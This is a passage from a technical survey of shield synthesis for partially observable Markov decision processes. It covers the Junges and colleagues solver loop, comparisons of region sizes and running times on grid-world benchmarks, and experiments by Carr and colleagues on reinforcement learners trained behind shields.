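### The complete loop

With all refinements, the algorithm works as follows:

1. For each observation, store the set of goal states that produce it. Enlarge this first region by graph search.
2. Put the constraints for the POMDP on the solver's stack, followed by those for the stored sets.
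3. Put the demand for a new support on top and call the solver.
4. If no policy satisfies the formula, stop and return the stored sets.
5. Otherwise, fix the policy's actions for the observations where it covers something new. Call the solver again to cover more states with these actions, until it finds no more.
6. For each observation, store the set of visited states, and drop any stored set that it contains.
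7. Enlarge the region by graph search.
8. Take the old demand off the stack, add constraints for the new sets, and go back to step 3.

Every successful pass through the loop adds at least one support to the region. A POMDP has only finitely many supports, so the loop must end. In theory, it could take exponentially many passes.

Junges and colleagues also describe a variant for designers who only want a policy for one starting support. Each pass begins by checking whether the solver can already find a policy that covers the start. For an agent that starts in {6, 7, 8} in the maze, the solver can't find one at first, but it can once the region contains the junctions. The variant can stop there, usually with a much smaller region.

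### Why the region is safe to use at any time

Every stored set is winning, by induction on the solver's answers. The first region contains only goal states, so it is winning. Suppose every set stored so far is winning, and the solver then finds a new policy. An agent that starts in one of the new supports and follows this policy never enters a forbidden state, and every state it can visit has a path to the goal or to a handover. By the argument used for the exact algorithm, the agent almost surely reaches one of the two. At a handover, its support lies inside a stored set, from which an earlier policy wins.

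The region is also productive. The combined policy never leaves the stored supports, so the shield allows all its actions, and these actions give every state a path to the goal. Junges and colleagues prove that the region is productive after every pass, although their definition requires only a path from each support.

The solver cannot miss a hidden trap because the ranks apply to states, not supports. In the four-state example with such a trap, it can never mark state 2 as visited, so it never adds {1, 2} or {0} to the region.

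A designer who runs out of time can therefore stop the loop after any pass and build a shield from the winning region found so far. The shield may be stricter than necessary, but its guarantee holds. The exact algorithm cannot safely be stopped early. It starts with too many supports and deletes losing ones, so the remaining set may still contain supports from which the agent cannot win.

### Why the loop may stop too early

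When the solver finds no further policy, the region may still be missing some winning supports. The formula covers only policies that are memoryless up to the handover, apart from the one extra action, and a missing support may need a more complicated policy.

If one action leads from a support B only to supports in the region, the solver can take that action and switch. Each observation that can follow determines exactly one next support, so one shortcut per observation is enough. Working backwards from the goal in this way, the loop finds every support from which some policy reaches the goal surely, meaning in every possible run.

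Growing the region is difficult when each attempt to enter it may fail and leave the agent outside. The loop can handle these cases if a simple policy can keep trying, as in the slippery maze, where the agent repeats the failed move. The loop stops making progress if the agent has to try different actions in turn.

For example, suppose a vault has two levers and two internal modes that look the same from outside. In the first mode, pulling the left lever opens the vault with probability one half and otherwise switches it to the second mode. In the second mode, pulling the right lever opens the vault with probability one half and otherwise switches it back to the first. In either mode, pulling the other lever sets off an alarm, which the agent must avoid.

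An agent that knows the initial mode can alternate between the levers to open the vault almost surely without ever setting off the alarm. Both single-mode supports are therefore winning.

The loop finds neither support. To win from the first mode, the policy has to pull the left lever, which may put the vault in the second mode. If the policy does not switch, it has to treat both modes alike, so it will pull the left lever again and set off the alarm. If it switches, it needs a stored set that contains the second mode, and none exists. The same happens if the solver starts with the second mode. Each support could enter the region if the other were already there, but neither can enter first, so the loop stops with only the open vault in its region.

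Junges and colleagues explain this in terms of fixed points. The maximal winning region is the largest set of supports that satisfies the conditions for winning, and the exact algorithm approaches it from above by deleting supports. Their loop grows a region from below and stops at the smallest set it cannot extend. An algorithm that works from above has to rule out every possible policy for each support it deletes. The loop avoids this by searching for supports with simple policies.

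If the region doesn't contain the initial support, the designer has no shield for that start, as in the vault. Junges and colleagues found that the loop's regions matched the maximal ones on the benchmarks that the decision-diagram method could also solve.

### What added memory costs

The designer can make the loop find more supports by adding memory to the model, in the same way as for a single controller.

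Two memory states are enough for the vault. In the first, the policy pulls the left lever and moves to the second, where it pulls the right lever and moves back. The two modes now appear with different observations along the agent's path, so a memoryless policy for the larger model can treat them differently. One solver answer then covers both single-mode supports.

With enough memory, the algorithm finds the maximal region, but the enlarged model may be exponentially large, which the loop was meant to avoid. With less memory, a failed search does not prove that the region is maximal.

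The memory that the solver loop needs depends on how much the shortcuts help. They don't help in the 13-state model with loops of two, three and five cells, where the agent has to count 30 loop cells in a row before it can safely exit. Every step can send the agent back to the start, and so can the exit action. No support outside the goal can therefore join the winning region before the start does, so a single solver answer has to contain the entire count. This takes 30 memory states and a model with 390 states.

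### What Storm offers today

Junges and colleagues implemented the loop in Storm, using the SMT solver z3, and published their source code, models and logs. Storm's publications page lists their paper among those whose features are to a substantial extent part of the released program. It lists Carr and colleagues' work on shielded learners separately, among papers that use Storm as a component.

A designer who wants to compute a winning region will find less help in the documentation. Storm's program for POMDPs, storm-pomdp, is missing from the table of programs in the user guide. Storm (2020) announced a significant extension of storm-pomdp with version 1.6.0. A later entry in Storm's *Releases* describes further changes, including simpler code for quantitative analysis and an interface for exploring beliefs interactively.

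Storm's release announcements from March and May 2026 do not mention POMDPs. The March release, version 1.12.0, adds support for Markov chains whose probabilities are known only to lie in certain intervals (Storm, 2026). The main additions in the May release, version 1.13.0, include a new file format and support for verifying monitors (Storm, 2026).

The current tutorial for Storm's Python interface, *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), covers POMDPs for a different purpose. It computes the probability of winning a children's board game where players must pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. In one version, someone steals fruit before the game begins, and the players see only which kinds are left. Storm explores the possible beliefs and computes a lower and an upper bound on the best winning probability. Both bounds are 0.65986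 to five decimal places, and the probability rises to 0.66574 if the players can see all the fruit.

Such bounds cannot replace a winning region because they apply to one initial belief, whereas a shield has to classify every support the agent may encounter. A lower bound of 0.99999 also leaves open whether any policy wins with probability exactly one. The tutorial does not show how to compute winning regions or shields, so the code Junges and colleagues published with their experiments remains the most direct example to follow.

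## Region sizes and running times compared

Junges and colleagues tested the solver loop on six grid worlds and compared it with the two older methods: the single solver query for a small controller and the exact computation with decision diagrams.

### Six grid worlds

Each world is an N × N grid. Junges and colleagues tested two versions of each, which differ in the size of the grid or, for Intercept, only in how far the robot can see:

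- **Rocks.** Two rocks are each either valuable or dangerous, and the agent can find out which by sampling a rock from a neighbouring cell. It has to bring a valuable rock to a drop-off zone and never collect a dangerous one.
- **Refuel.** A rover travels from one corner to the opposite one, around an obstacle on the diagonal. Every move uses energy, and charging stations refill the battery. The rover's readings of its position and battery level are noisy.
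- **Evade.** A robot has to reach a destination while a faster agent hunts it. The robot sees only nearby cells but can scan the whole grid instead of moving. It can also retreat to an area that the other agent cannot enter.
- **Intercept.** The roles are reversed, and the robot has to meet another agent before that agent leaves through one of two exits. The robot sees nearby cells and a corridor in the centre.
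- **Avoid.** A robot has to keep its distance from patrols that follow fixed routes at uncertain speed.
- **Obstacle.** The agent has to find the exit of a grid with fixed traps. It is unsure of its starting cell and of how far each move takes it, and it observes only whether it is on a trap or at the exit.

In a name such as Refuel(6,8), the first number is N. The second is the battery capacity in Refuel and the range of vision in Evade, Intercept and Avoid.

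The models have between 37 and 13,021 states, and between 350,000 and about 10²⁶ belief supports. The two numbers are only loosely related. Obstacle(6) has 37 states, but 30 of them give the same observation, and those 30 form 2³⁰ − 1 supports, or about 1.1 billion. Obstacle(8) has 65 states and about as many supports as Avoid(7,4), which has 13,021 states.

### Running times

All runs used one core of a MacBook Pro, with 6 GB of memory and a 15-minute limit. One version of the loop continued until the solver found no new support, and the other stopped as soon as the region covered the start.

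Junges and colleagues also ran the single query in two versions. In the first, they searched by hand for the smallest number of memory states that gave a policy, and then for the smallest path limit k, in steps of five. In the second, they always used two memory states and k = 30. The table gives all times in seconds.

| Model | States | Loop, to the end | Loop, until start covered | Query, hand-picked | Query, preset | Exact |
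|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks(4) | 331 | 19 | 17 | 120 | timeout | 400 |
| Rocks(6) | 816 | 753 | 226 | none found | timeout | timeout |
| Refuel(6,8) | 270 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 219 |
| Refuel(7,7) | 302 | 3 | 2 | < 1 | 37 | out of memory |
| Evade(6,2) | 4,232 | 142 | 49 | 12 | timeout | timeout |
| Evade(7,2) | 8,108 | 613 | 576 | 270 | timeout | timeout |
| Avoid(6,3) | 5,976 | 167 | 10 | 22 | timeout | timeout |
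| Avoid(7,4) | 13,021 | 745 | 40 | 53 | timeout | timeout |
| Intercept(7,1) | 4,705 | 116 | 11 | 8 | 28 | timeout |
| Intercept(7,2) | 4,705 | 86 | 2 | 1 | 18 | timeout |
| Obstacle(6) | 37 | 2 | < 1 | 1 | no policy | 6 |
| Obstacle(8) | 65 | 30 | < 1 | 195 | no policy | out of memory |

The loop finished on all twelve models, while the exact method finished on three and took 3 to 37 times as long on those. A small change in the model could make the exact method fail. It solved Refuel(6,8) but ran out of memory on Refuel(7,7), which has only 32 more states and which the loop solved in half the time it needed for Refuel(6,8).

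When only a policy for the start was needed, the hand-picked query was faster than the loop on five models, slower on six and equally fast on one, but these times exclude the search for its parameters. The best number of memory states ranged from one to six and the best k from 10 to 50, and for Rocks(6) the search found no combination that worked.

The preset query can be slow to solve when its parameters are larger than necessary. Its two memory states and k = 30 are enough for at least nine of the models, but the solver finished in time on only four. In Refuel(7,7), raising k from 15 to 30 increased the time from under a second to 37 seconds. In Evade(7,2), the solver took 270 seconds with one memory state and timed out with two, although the policy needed only one.

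Better tools might have made the single query more competitive. Chatterjee and colleagues had already proposed using incremental SAT solving, which reuses work between similar formulas, to find the smallest winning policy, and this could have automated part of the search for parameters. The comparison also leaves out Pandey and Rintanen's acyclic encoding, which needs no path limit, though the designer would still have had to choose the amount of memory.

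Shortcuts help most on Obstacle. A single policy for Obstacle(8) needs five memory states, and the solver took 195 seconds to find one. The loop combined twelve simpler policies to cover the same start in under a second.

### Many quick calls or a few slow ones

The number of passes through the loop depends on how many states look alike. In Rocks, Refuel and Obstacle, each observation matches 5 to 16 states on average, and the loop took 30 to 284 passes to finish. In Evade, Avoid and Intercept, each observation matches about two states, and the loop took 3 to 8 passes.

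The time per solver call shows the opposite pattern. For Rocks(6), the program called the solver 13,650 times, averaging about 0.06 seconds per call. Avoid(7,4) needed 1,027 calls, but they took about 0.7 seconds each because the formula covers 16 times as many states.

This also explains why the number of states is a poor predictor of what the loop can solve. In their 2025 paper on splitting models, Carr and colleagues computed shields for larger versions of four of the worlds, with 32 GB of memory and a limit of 100,000 seconds (almost 28 hours). The table shows where the unsplit computation stopped working.

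| World | Largest model solved | Time | Next size, timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | N = 16, 257 states | 6,314 s | N = 20, 401 states |
| Refuel | N = 10, 1,201 states | 816 s | N = 16, 4,609 states |
| Evade | N = 8, 10,368 states | 1,510 s | N = 10, 16,391 states |
| Intercept | N = 10, 9,690 states | 1,861 s | N = 16, 49,235 states |

Carr and colleagues put the practical limit at around 10,000 states. The results for Evade and Intercept fit that limit, but the computation already fails on Obstacle at 401 states because nearly all its cells look alike. It took 1,605 seconds when the same grid was split into smaller models. For the smallest Refuel, Evade and Intercept models, Carr and colleagues list 6, 142 and 116 seconds, the same times as in 2021. They probably copied these figures, since the hardware was different, so the times for the small and large models may not be directly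 comparable.

### Are the regions maximal?

Junges and colleagues report that the loop's regions were maximal on their benchmarks. The exact method finished only on Rocks(4), Refuel(6,8) and Obstacle(6), so it could confirm this for just those three models.

For some of the others, the sizes of the regions provide indirect evidence. The table compares them with the total number of supports.

| Model | All supports | Region, loop to the end | Region, until start covered |
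|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks(4) | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁴ |
| Rocks(6) | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10¹³ |
| Refuel(6,8) | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 8.4 × 10⁶ |
| Refuel(7,7) | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁸ | 3.7 × 10⁴ |
| Evade(6,2) | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 5.0 × 10⁷ |
| Evade(7,2) | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 4.2 × 10¹¹ | 1.0 × 10¹¹ |
| Avoid(6,3) | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁵ |
| Avoid(7,4) | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ |
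| Intercept(7,1) | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 9.2 × 10⁴ | 6.2 × 10³ |
| Intercept(7,2) | 2.7 × 10⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁴ | 2.1 × 10³ |
| Obstacle(6) | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 4.1 × 10⁷ | 4.1 × 10⁵ |
| Obstacle(8) | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 4.5 × 10⁹ |

In Rocks(6) and both Avoid models, the region contains nearly every support, so it can't be missing a large share of the winning ones. In the two Evade models, it contains more than 90 percent of all supports.

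In the remaining four models, Refuel(7,7), Obstacle(8) and the two Intercept models, the region contains less than one percent of all supports. The other supports may all be losing. In Refuel(6,8), the exact method confirmed that a region with only 0.02 percent of the supports was maximal, so a small share does not indicate that winning supports are missing. But whether the region is maximal in these four models remains untested.

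The exact method's simpler test for winning can accept hidden traps, which the loop never does. The test cannot have accepted any in the three solved models, since both methods found the same regions there.

### What the sizes say about freedom

In Refuel(6,8), stopping the loop once the region covers the start gives 8.4 million supports. Running it to the end takes four more seconds and gives about 10¹¹. In Evade(6,2), running to the end increases the region from 50 million supports to 100 million and takes another minute and a half. The largest relative gap is in Rocks(6), where the full region is about four trillion times the size of the smaller one.

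These ratios make the difference look larger than it is. Adding one state to a set of states that share an observation doubles the number of its subsets, so 14 extra states can multiply the size of a region by about 16,000. That is more than the gap in Refuel(6,8), which is a factor of about 14,000. The factor of two in Evade(6,2) could come from a single extra state.

Many of the supports also never occur. The total for Obstacle(6) counts every set of look-alike cells, whether or not any sequence of moves and observations can lead to it. In the cheese maze, an agent that starts with support {6, 7, 8} can encounter only 10 of the 14 winning supports, because it knows its exact cell as soon as it reaches a junction. A region without the other four, {2, 4}, {6, 7}, {6, 8} and {7, 8}, would restrict this agent in the same way as the maximal region.

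Even for supports that do occur, we cannot infer from the size of the region how many actions the shield blocks. The solver's first answer in the maze gave a region of eight supports, 57 percent of the maximum. For an agent that starts in cell 1, the supports in this region that it can encounter before the goal offer 13 moves in total. The shield blocks only two of them, the moves south from cells 1 and 5.

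Even a small gap in the region can greatly restrict an agent. If the maximal region lacked only {4} and {2, 4}, it would still have 12 of its 14 supports, but an agent that starts in cell 1 could never enter the eastern half of the maze.

### Random walks behind the shield

Junges and colleagues also recorded videos of a shielded agent moving at random through the grids. It never entered a forbidden state and always reached the goal eventually, although it took many steps. Agents without a shield did not always reach the goal. The larger regions visibly gave the agent more room to move.

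They later measured this freedom directly, as the fraction of available actions along a path that the shield allowed. Averages over 250 paths for each type of shield supported the same conclusion.

This ratio is a better measure than the number of supports, because it counts blocked actions and includes only situations that the agent encounters. But it depends on where the agent goes. A shield that confines the agent to an open area can score well, because there is little to block there, even if it closes off the rest of the grid.

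One remedy is to evaluate both shields on the same histories. If the smaller region lies inside the larger one, every support an agent reaches under the stricter shield is in both regions, so one can count the actions that only the more permissive shield allows. The share of the grid the agent can still visit and the number of steps it needs to reach the goal would show other effects of the restriction. For a learner, the most relevant measure is the reward it earns after training.

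### Counting failed, stuck and safe runs

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, judge shields by how runs end. They count a run as failed if it enters a forbidden state, stuck if the shield blocks every action, and safe if neither happens within a fixed number of steps. They tested several shields with a trained controller, using 200 runs for each setting. Two of their four test problems are versions of Obstacle and Refuel with different observations.

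Their version of Obstacle has 50 states and three observations. With a shield based on belief supports, 98 to 99 percent of runs got stuck within the 25-step limit, and most of the others failed. By contrast, every run reached the goal in the random walks of 2021.

The shield always leaves at least one action if the region is deadlock-free, the agent starts inside it, and the model has the right transitions and observations. Nearly all the stuck runs must therefore have violated one of these conditions. The change to the observations matters because noisier readings produce larger supports, which are less likely to be winning.

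Scarbro and Mangal could not compute the support-based shield for Refuel. Their version has 344 states and too many reachable supports for the program, which listed them one by one. The solver loop avoids this limit of explicit search. It needed three seconds for the 302-state version from 2021, but that does not show how it would perform on the new one, in which the agent no longer observes directly whether it has crashed or run out of fuel.

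They made this change because a trained controller could solve the original Refuel almost perfectly without a shield, so a shield could do little to improve safety. A benchmark can therefore be useful for measuring how long a region takes to compute but of little use for measuring how much the shield protects a trained agent.

The three rates also do not measure whether the agent reaches the goal, since a run counts as safe even if the agent moves back and forth until time runs out. On the 2021 models, they could not distinguish between the two stopping rules either. Both regions contain the start and are productive, so no run behind either shield can fail or get stuck. Comparing those shields requires counting the allowed actions or the runs that reach the goal within a step limit.

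## Learners trained behind a shield

A random walk can test whether a shield keeps an agent safe, but a learner also has to earn reward. At AAAI 2023, Carr and colleagues presented experiments with learners in the six grid worlds that Junges and colleagues had used to test the solver loop. The shielded learners never entered a forbidden state and, on average, earned more reward than unshielded ones. In some worlds, however, the shield made little difference, and under a tight time limit it lowered the reward.

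### Six worlds and five learning methods

Carr and colleagues used one version of each world, ranging from 37 to 5,976 states. Computing the shields took between 2 and 167 seconds, the same as running the solver loop to the end.

The experiments used five deep reinforcement learning methods, which all use a neural network to choose actions. DQN and its variant DDQN estimate how much future reward each action will bring and usually take the action with the highest estimate. REINFORCE, PPO and SAC adjust action probabilities directly. Only the SAC network had a memory, so the other learners could react only to their current input. REINFORCE trained for 5,000 episodes and the other methods for 100,000 steps.

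Each learner was trained both with and without the shield. Some learners received only the observation as input, while others also received the current belief support. Comparing these setups separates the benefit of knowing the support from the benefit of blocking actions.

The rewards differ between the worlds:

| World | Reward for success | Penalty for failure | Cost per step | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
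| Rocks | 10 for collecting a valuable rock, 10 for delivering it | 10 | none | 100 |
| Refuel | 10 | none | none | 100 |
| Evade | 10 | none | none | 350 |
| Avoid | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 100 |
| Intercept | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 100 |
| Obstacle | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 100 |

In Refuel and Evade, an agent that fails loses only the reward it could have earned.

### Where the mask goes

In methods that learn probabilities, the network gives each action a score h(a). The mask removes the forbidden actions before the program turns these scores into probabilities:

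π(a) = exp h(a) / Σ exp h(b), where the sum runs over the allowed actions b

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, gave a theoretical justification for this practice, which was already common in programs that play strategy games. According to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), they proved that the training updates remain unbiased, meaning correct on average.

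Masking actions works only if the learner uses the masked probabilities in its updates. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues put a wrapper around PPO that removed unavailable actions, and learning sometimes broke down completely. Suppose the network gives south a probability of 0.6, north 0.3 and east 0.1, and the wrapper removes south. The agent now goes north with probability 0.75, but the learner still calculates with 0.3. They got better results when the simulator replaced unavailable actions with random ones without informing the learner.

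A shield can also replace an unsafe action after the learner has chosen it. Koenighofer and colleagues warn that this can slow exploration and credit a reward to the wrong action. They recommend assigning the reward to the action that the shield carried out. Carr and colleagues avoided both problems by using the masking function of their learning library, TF-Agents.

### Violations during and after training

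Carr and colleagues counted how often REINFORCE violated the specification and averaged the results over the six worlds. In two of the settings, they removed the shield partway through training.

| Setting | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield, then sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield, then gradual switch-off | 27 | 5 |

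These numbers must be counts over the 5,000 episodes. The heading of their table calls them violations "per episode", but an episode can contain at most one. Without a shield, the learner therefore failed in 63 percent of its training episodes. If the counts after training also cover 5,000 episodes, the trained learner still failed in about 20 percent.

The zeros for the shielded learner follow from the theory, so they mainly confirm that the program works correctly. The second column is more informative because it shows that training alone did not make the learners safe.

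These averages can hide large differences between worlds. An average of 27 could mean 27 violations in each world, or 162 in one world and none in the others.

### Why safe episodes speed up learning

After each episode, REINFORCE makes the actions taken in it more likely if the total reward was high. It can't learn how to reach a goal from episodes that never get there. In Evade, a random policy without a shield reaches the goal in about 1 percent of episodes, so nearly all early episodes give no reward.

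The shield helps most clearly in Obstacle. A random policy without a shield crashes after about 12 steps on average, and about 95 percent of its episodes end with a large penalty. With the shield, the same policy cannot crash and takes about 47 steps on average to reach the exit. The learner therefore sees a successful route in most episodes, compared with at most one in twenty without the shield.

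Carr and colleagues also describe a schematic world with three regions. Region A is safe but has no path to the goal. In region B, every path leads to the goal, and in region C there is a small risk of entering a forbidden state. A learner that chooses at random enters B in a third of its episodes. If the goal is closer in C than in B, the learner may start to prefer C before it has ever entered a forbidden state there. A reach-avoid shield blocks A and C, so the learner spends every episode in B.

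Blocking actions may also keep learners from drawing wrong conclusions. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* examines learners that can choose invalid actions, such as forbidden moves in a game. When training makes an action less likely where it is invalid, the learner's network also makes that action less likely in situations the learner has not visited yet, including those where it is valid.

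Penalties for unsafe actions could have a similar effect. In the cheese maze, going south is fatal in cells 6 and 8 but necessary in cell 7. A learner that often dies this way may stop going south altogether before it has tried it in cell 7. A shielded learner never receives those penalties.

### Knowing the support is not enough

A learner that receives the belief support as input doesn't have to work it out from its history. Carr and colleagues give the example of an early signal, orange or blue, that determines which action is correct much later. A learner without memory cannot solve this task from observations alone, but the support shows which signal appeared.

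The support can also make a learner safer, because it distinguishes when an action is harmless from when it is dangerous. The paper's example is switching on a light, which is usually safe but not if there is a gas leak. But the support only describes where the agent may be now. An unshielded learner still had to find out by trial and error what each action leads to, so it kept violating the specification even with the support as input.

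One episode in Obstacle shows how a learner can take a dangerous action even when it is given the support. The agent could be in either of two neighbouring columns, and going south was dangerous in one of them. DQN estimated a future reward of 784 for south and 733 for west, so the agent went south. It went south again on the next step and hit a trap. When the support contained only cells in the dangerous column, the estimate for south was −456.

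Such a choice can be reasonable for a learner that maximises average reward. If an action leads to the exit with probability 0.9 and to a trap with probability 0.1, its expected reward before step costs is 0.9 · 1,000 − 0.1 · 1,000 = 800. The shield forbids the action because it can lead to a trap.

Carr and colleagues then gave an unshielded learner all the information available to the shield: the observation, the support and the list of allowed actions. A shielded learner with only the observation still performed far better in Obstacle. The unshielded learner had the list but first had to learn to follow it.

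Knowing the support also helped shielded learners. In Obstacle, REINFORCE needed about 2,000 episodes to learn from observations alone, and far fewer with the support. Carr and colleagues explain that without the support, the learner must first work out which states an observation could represent. But their REINFORCE network has no memory, and nearly all cells in Obstacle look alike, so the network cannot tell them apart from observations alone. It can learn only a general preference for some directions, while the mask blocks dangerous moves at each point.

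They also tested fully observable versions of the worlds for comparison. REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in all six, even without a shield, so much of the worlds' difficulty comes from the hidden state.

Another common remedy for rare rewards is to add small rewards for progress, such as getting closer to the target. These rewards sped up learning in roughly the first 1,000 episodes, but could lower final performance. They also seemed to encourage risky exploration in unshielded learners.

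### Where the shield makes little difference

In Evade, a random policy behind the shield reached the goal in only 8 percent of episodes, though this was eight times the rate without a shield. After training, the shielded learner was only slightly better than the unshielded one.

One reason is that the shield rarely restricts the agent in this world, where the winning region contains more than 90 percent of all supports. When it does block an action, another is often just as good. In one episode, the shield blocked a move south, and the agent went east instead. Later it blocked both south and east, and the agent scanned the grid, which shrank its support.

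The unsafe actions in Evade also have a low probability of causing a collision. An unshielded learner can usually take them without colliding, so its average reward is almost as high as a shielded learner's. The shield still removes the risk, but this barely shows in the reward curves.

In Avoid, the agent can be safe without making progress. Unshielded learners often settled on staying in their starting corner, out of reach of the patrols, and a shield doesn't prevent this. An agent that stays there loses one point per step, or 100 points per episode, while the best policy earns 991.

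Large penalties can encourage this kind of caution. Hudák and colleagues do not penalise failure during training because they found that such penalties usually make policies too conservative. A designer using a shield could also drop the penalties, and the shield would prevent violations.

The benefit also depends on the learning method. In Intercept, every method Carr and colleagues compared did better with a shield, but DQN and DDQN still had trouble finding the best policy. Carr and colleagues suggest that these methods may not have had enough data to make use of the support.

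### When safety costs reward

A shield can also lower the reward, as it does in Refuel. The rover's moves have uncertain results. With some luck it can reach the goal without recharging, but otherwise it runs out of fuel. The shield makes the rover turn back and recharge just before it could get too far from a station, so it may need several attempts to reach the goal.

Carr, Jansen and colleagues compared limits of 13, 25, 50 and 150 steps per episode in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*, an earlier version of the study. With a limit of 13, the unshielded learner reached the goal in many episodes by risking an empty battery, while the shielded learner never reached it. This disadvantage faded as the limit increased, because the shielded rover had more time to try again.

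The unshielded learner's behavior follows from the rewards. Running out of fuel and running out of time both earn zero reward, so the learner has no reason to prefer one failure over the other. The shield instead enforces reaching the goal eventually without ever running out of fuel.

A longer time limit solves the problem only if the real task allows the extra time. If the rover has to arrive within 13 steps, there may be no policy that always arrives in time and never runs out of fuel. Koenighofer and colleagues note that a shield cannot exist if no safe action exists, and that the practical solution then is to lower the safety requirements.

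### Switching the shield off

Carr and colleagues give two reasons for removing a shield after the initial training. The shield may be too strict, for example if entering some of the forbidden states is unfortunate but not dangerous. A trained network may also be easier to analyse without its shield.

REINFORCE learners trained behind the shield for 1,000 episodes before it was removed in one of two ways. In the sudden version, the shield was switched off all at once. In the gradual version, it was active with a probability that fell from 1 to 0.

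After its shield was suddenly switched off, the learner performed better than one trained without a shield, but it was far from safe. If all 1,867 violations happened in the last 4,000 episodes, it failed in 47 percent of them. The learner that never had a shield failed in at least 54 percent of its last 4,000 episodes, even if it failed in all of its first 1,000.

A shielded learner gets little information about which actions are dangerous. Forbidden actions have probability zero, so the learner never observes their consequences. Their scores don't appear in the formula for masked probabilities, so training changes them only indirectly, through parts of the network that also affect other scores.

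The cheese maze shows how a policy learned behind a shield can fail without it. Suppose a learner without memory receives only the observation and trains behind the shield, starting in one of the three legs with equal probability. When it observes openings to the north and south, the shield lets it choose between them only if it is certainly in cell 7, where going south leads to the goal, so the learner comes to prefer south for this observation. This policy is good behind the shield, but without the shield, an agent that always follows this preference goes south on its first move and enters a forbidden cell with probability two thirds.

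Giving this learner the support as input makes a safe policy possible, because {7} and {6, 7, 8} are now different inputs. But training behind the shield doesn't teach it to avoid south in {6, 7, 8}. The shield allows only north there, so north has probability one whatever its score, and the update for this choice is zero. The network may carry over its higher score for south from {7}.

Switching the shield off gradually lets the learner try some forbidden actions and learn from the results while the shield still blocks most of them. This leads to a few violations. The count of 27 partly depends on how quickly p falls, since the shield keeps preventing violations until it is fully off. The earlier version of the study describes a penalty for forbidden actions that shrinks over time, which could have a similar effect.

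### What the agent loses without the shield

The guarantee no longer holds once the shield is switched off, even if this is done gradually. Five violations in 5,000 episodes would be a rate of 0.1 percent, which may be acceptable for some tasks, but the specification requires the probability of a violation to be zero.

When a policy chooses actions at random and has no mask, the formula gives every action a positive probability, including those the shield used to block. If the shield came from the maximal winning region, no winning policy takes these actions, so the learner's policy violates the specification even if it is very unlikely to take them.

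If a policy always takes the highest-rated action, and the shield allows that action in every belief support the agent can reach, removing the shield does not change the policy's behaviour. A designer could check this by following the policy through the belief-support MDP. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) mentions discarding the shield once the learner has found an optimal policy or keeping it as a monitor. It recommends keeping it especially when the policy has no safety guarantee of its own.

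Removing the shield may not save much computation either. In their main switch-off experiment, Carr and colleagues used a learner that receives the belief support as input, so the program that tracks the support must keep running. The designer still needs the POMDP's graph and avoids only checking each action against the winning region.

Changing the shield during training also makes convergence harder to guarantee. Koenighofer and colleagues explain that a learning method that converges in ordinary MDPs also converges behind a fixed shield. For shields with a risk threshold, they describe the less drastic option of relaxing the threshold as the learner improves, while still blocking the most dangerous actions.

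### Stronger learners without shields

The unshielded learners in these experiments might have performed better with more tuning. Carr and colleagues mostly used the default settings from the TF-Agents examples and considered tuning each method for each world beyond the scope of their study. They did test different network sizes and learning rates for REINFORCE in Refuel and Obstacle.

Hudák and colleagues trained PPO without a safety shield on much larger versions of two of the worlds. Their network had a memory, and they tuned the training more carefully:

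| | Carr and colleagues, PPO | Hudák and colleagues, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Memory in the network | no | yes |
| Learning rate | 0.03 | 0.00016 |
| Discount factor | 1 | 0.995 |
| Training steps | 100,000 | about 33 million |
| States in Intercept | 4,705 | about 130,000 |
| States in Evade | 4,232 | about 314,000 |

The total is 33 million steps if each of the 4,000 training rounds collected 32 steps from each of 256 parallel simulations. Training took about 23 minutes. Hudák and colleagues also found that learning without discounting was unstable and broke down after several rounds, which suggests that the discount factor of 1 may have held back the earlier learners.

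Their learner reached the goal in 100 percent (rounded) of test episodes in Intercept and 85 percent in Evade, so an agent can learn to perform well in these worlds without a shield. The solver loop had timed out on a smaller Intercept model.

But this success rate is not a guarantee. Hudák and colleagues usually had a little over 2,000 test episodes, and a policy that fails on average once in 1,000 episodes has about a 14 percent chance of completing 2,000 without a failure. The rate also covers only the finished policy, not failures during training.

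To get firmer results, they converted the trained networks into small finite-state controllers and used Storm to calculate the probability that these reach the goal. It was 0.98 to 0.99 in Intercept and 0.84 to 0.85 in Evade. This calculation is useful in models that are too large for a shield because it gives the designer a reliable estimate of the remaining risk, though it does not remove that risk.

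Comparing equally well-trained learners with and without the shield would show how much of its speed advantage remains. A faster start matters less when simulated steps take little compute than when an agent learns in the real world, where it cannot collect 33 million steps and each violation does damage.

### Similar results in other experiments

In Carr and colleagues' 2025 paper on splitting models, 25 percent of runs without a shield succeeded during training and 40 percent afterwards. With a shield for the whole model, the rates were 90 and 95 percent. Since shielded learners had no violations, the remaining runs must have ended without reaching the goal in time.

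This paper is not an independent replication of the earlier study. It uses four of the same six worlds and the same five learning methods, and it reports exactly the same violation counts for unshielded learners, 3,153 and 1,023. New runs on a different selection of worlds would almost certainly have produced different counts, so these probably come from the earlier study.

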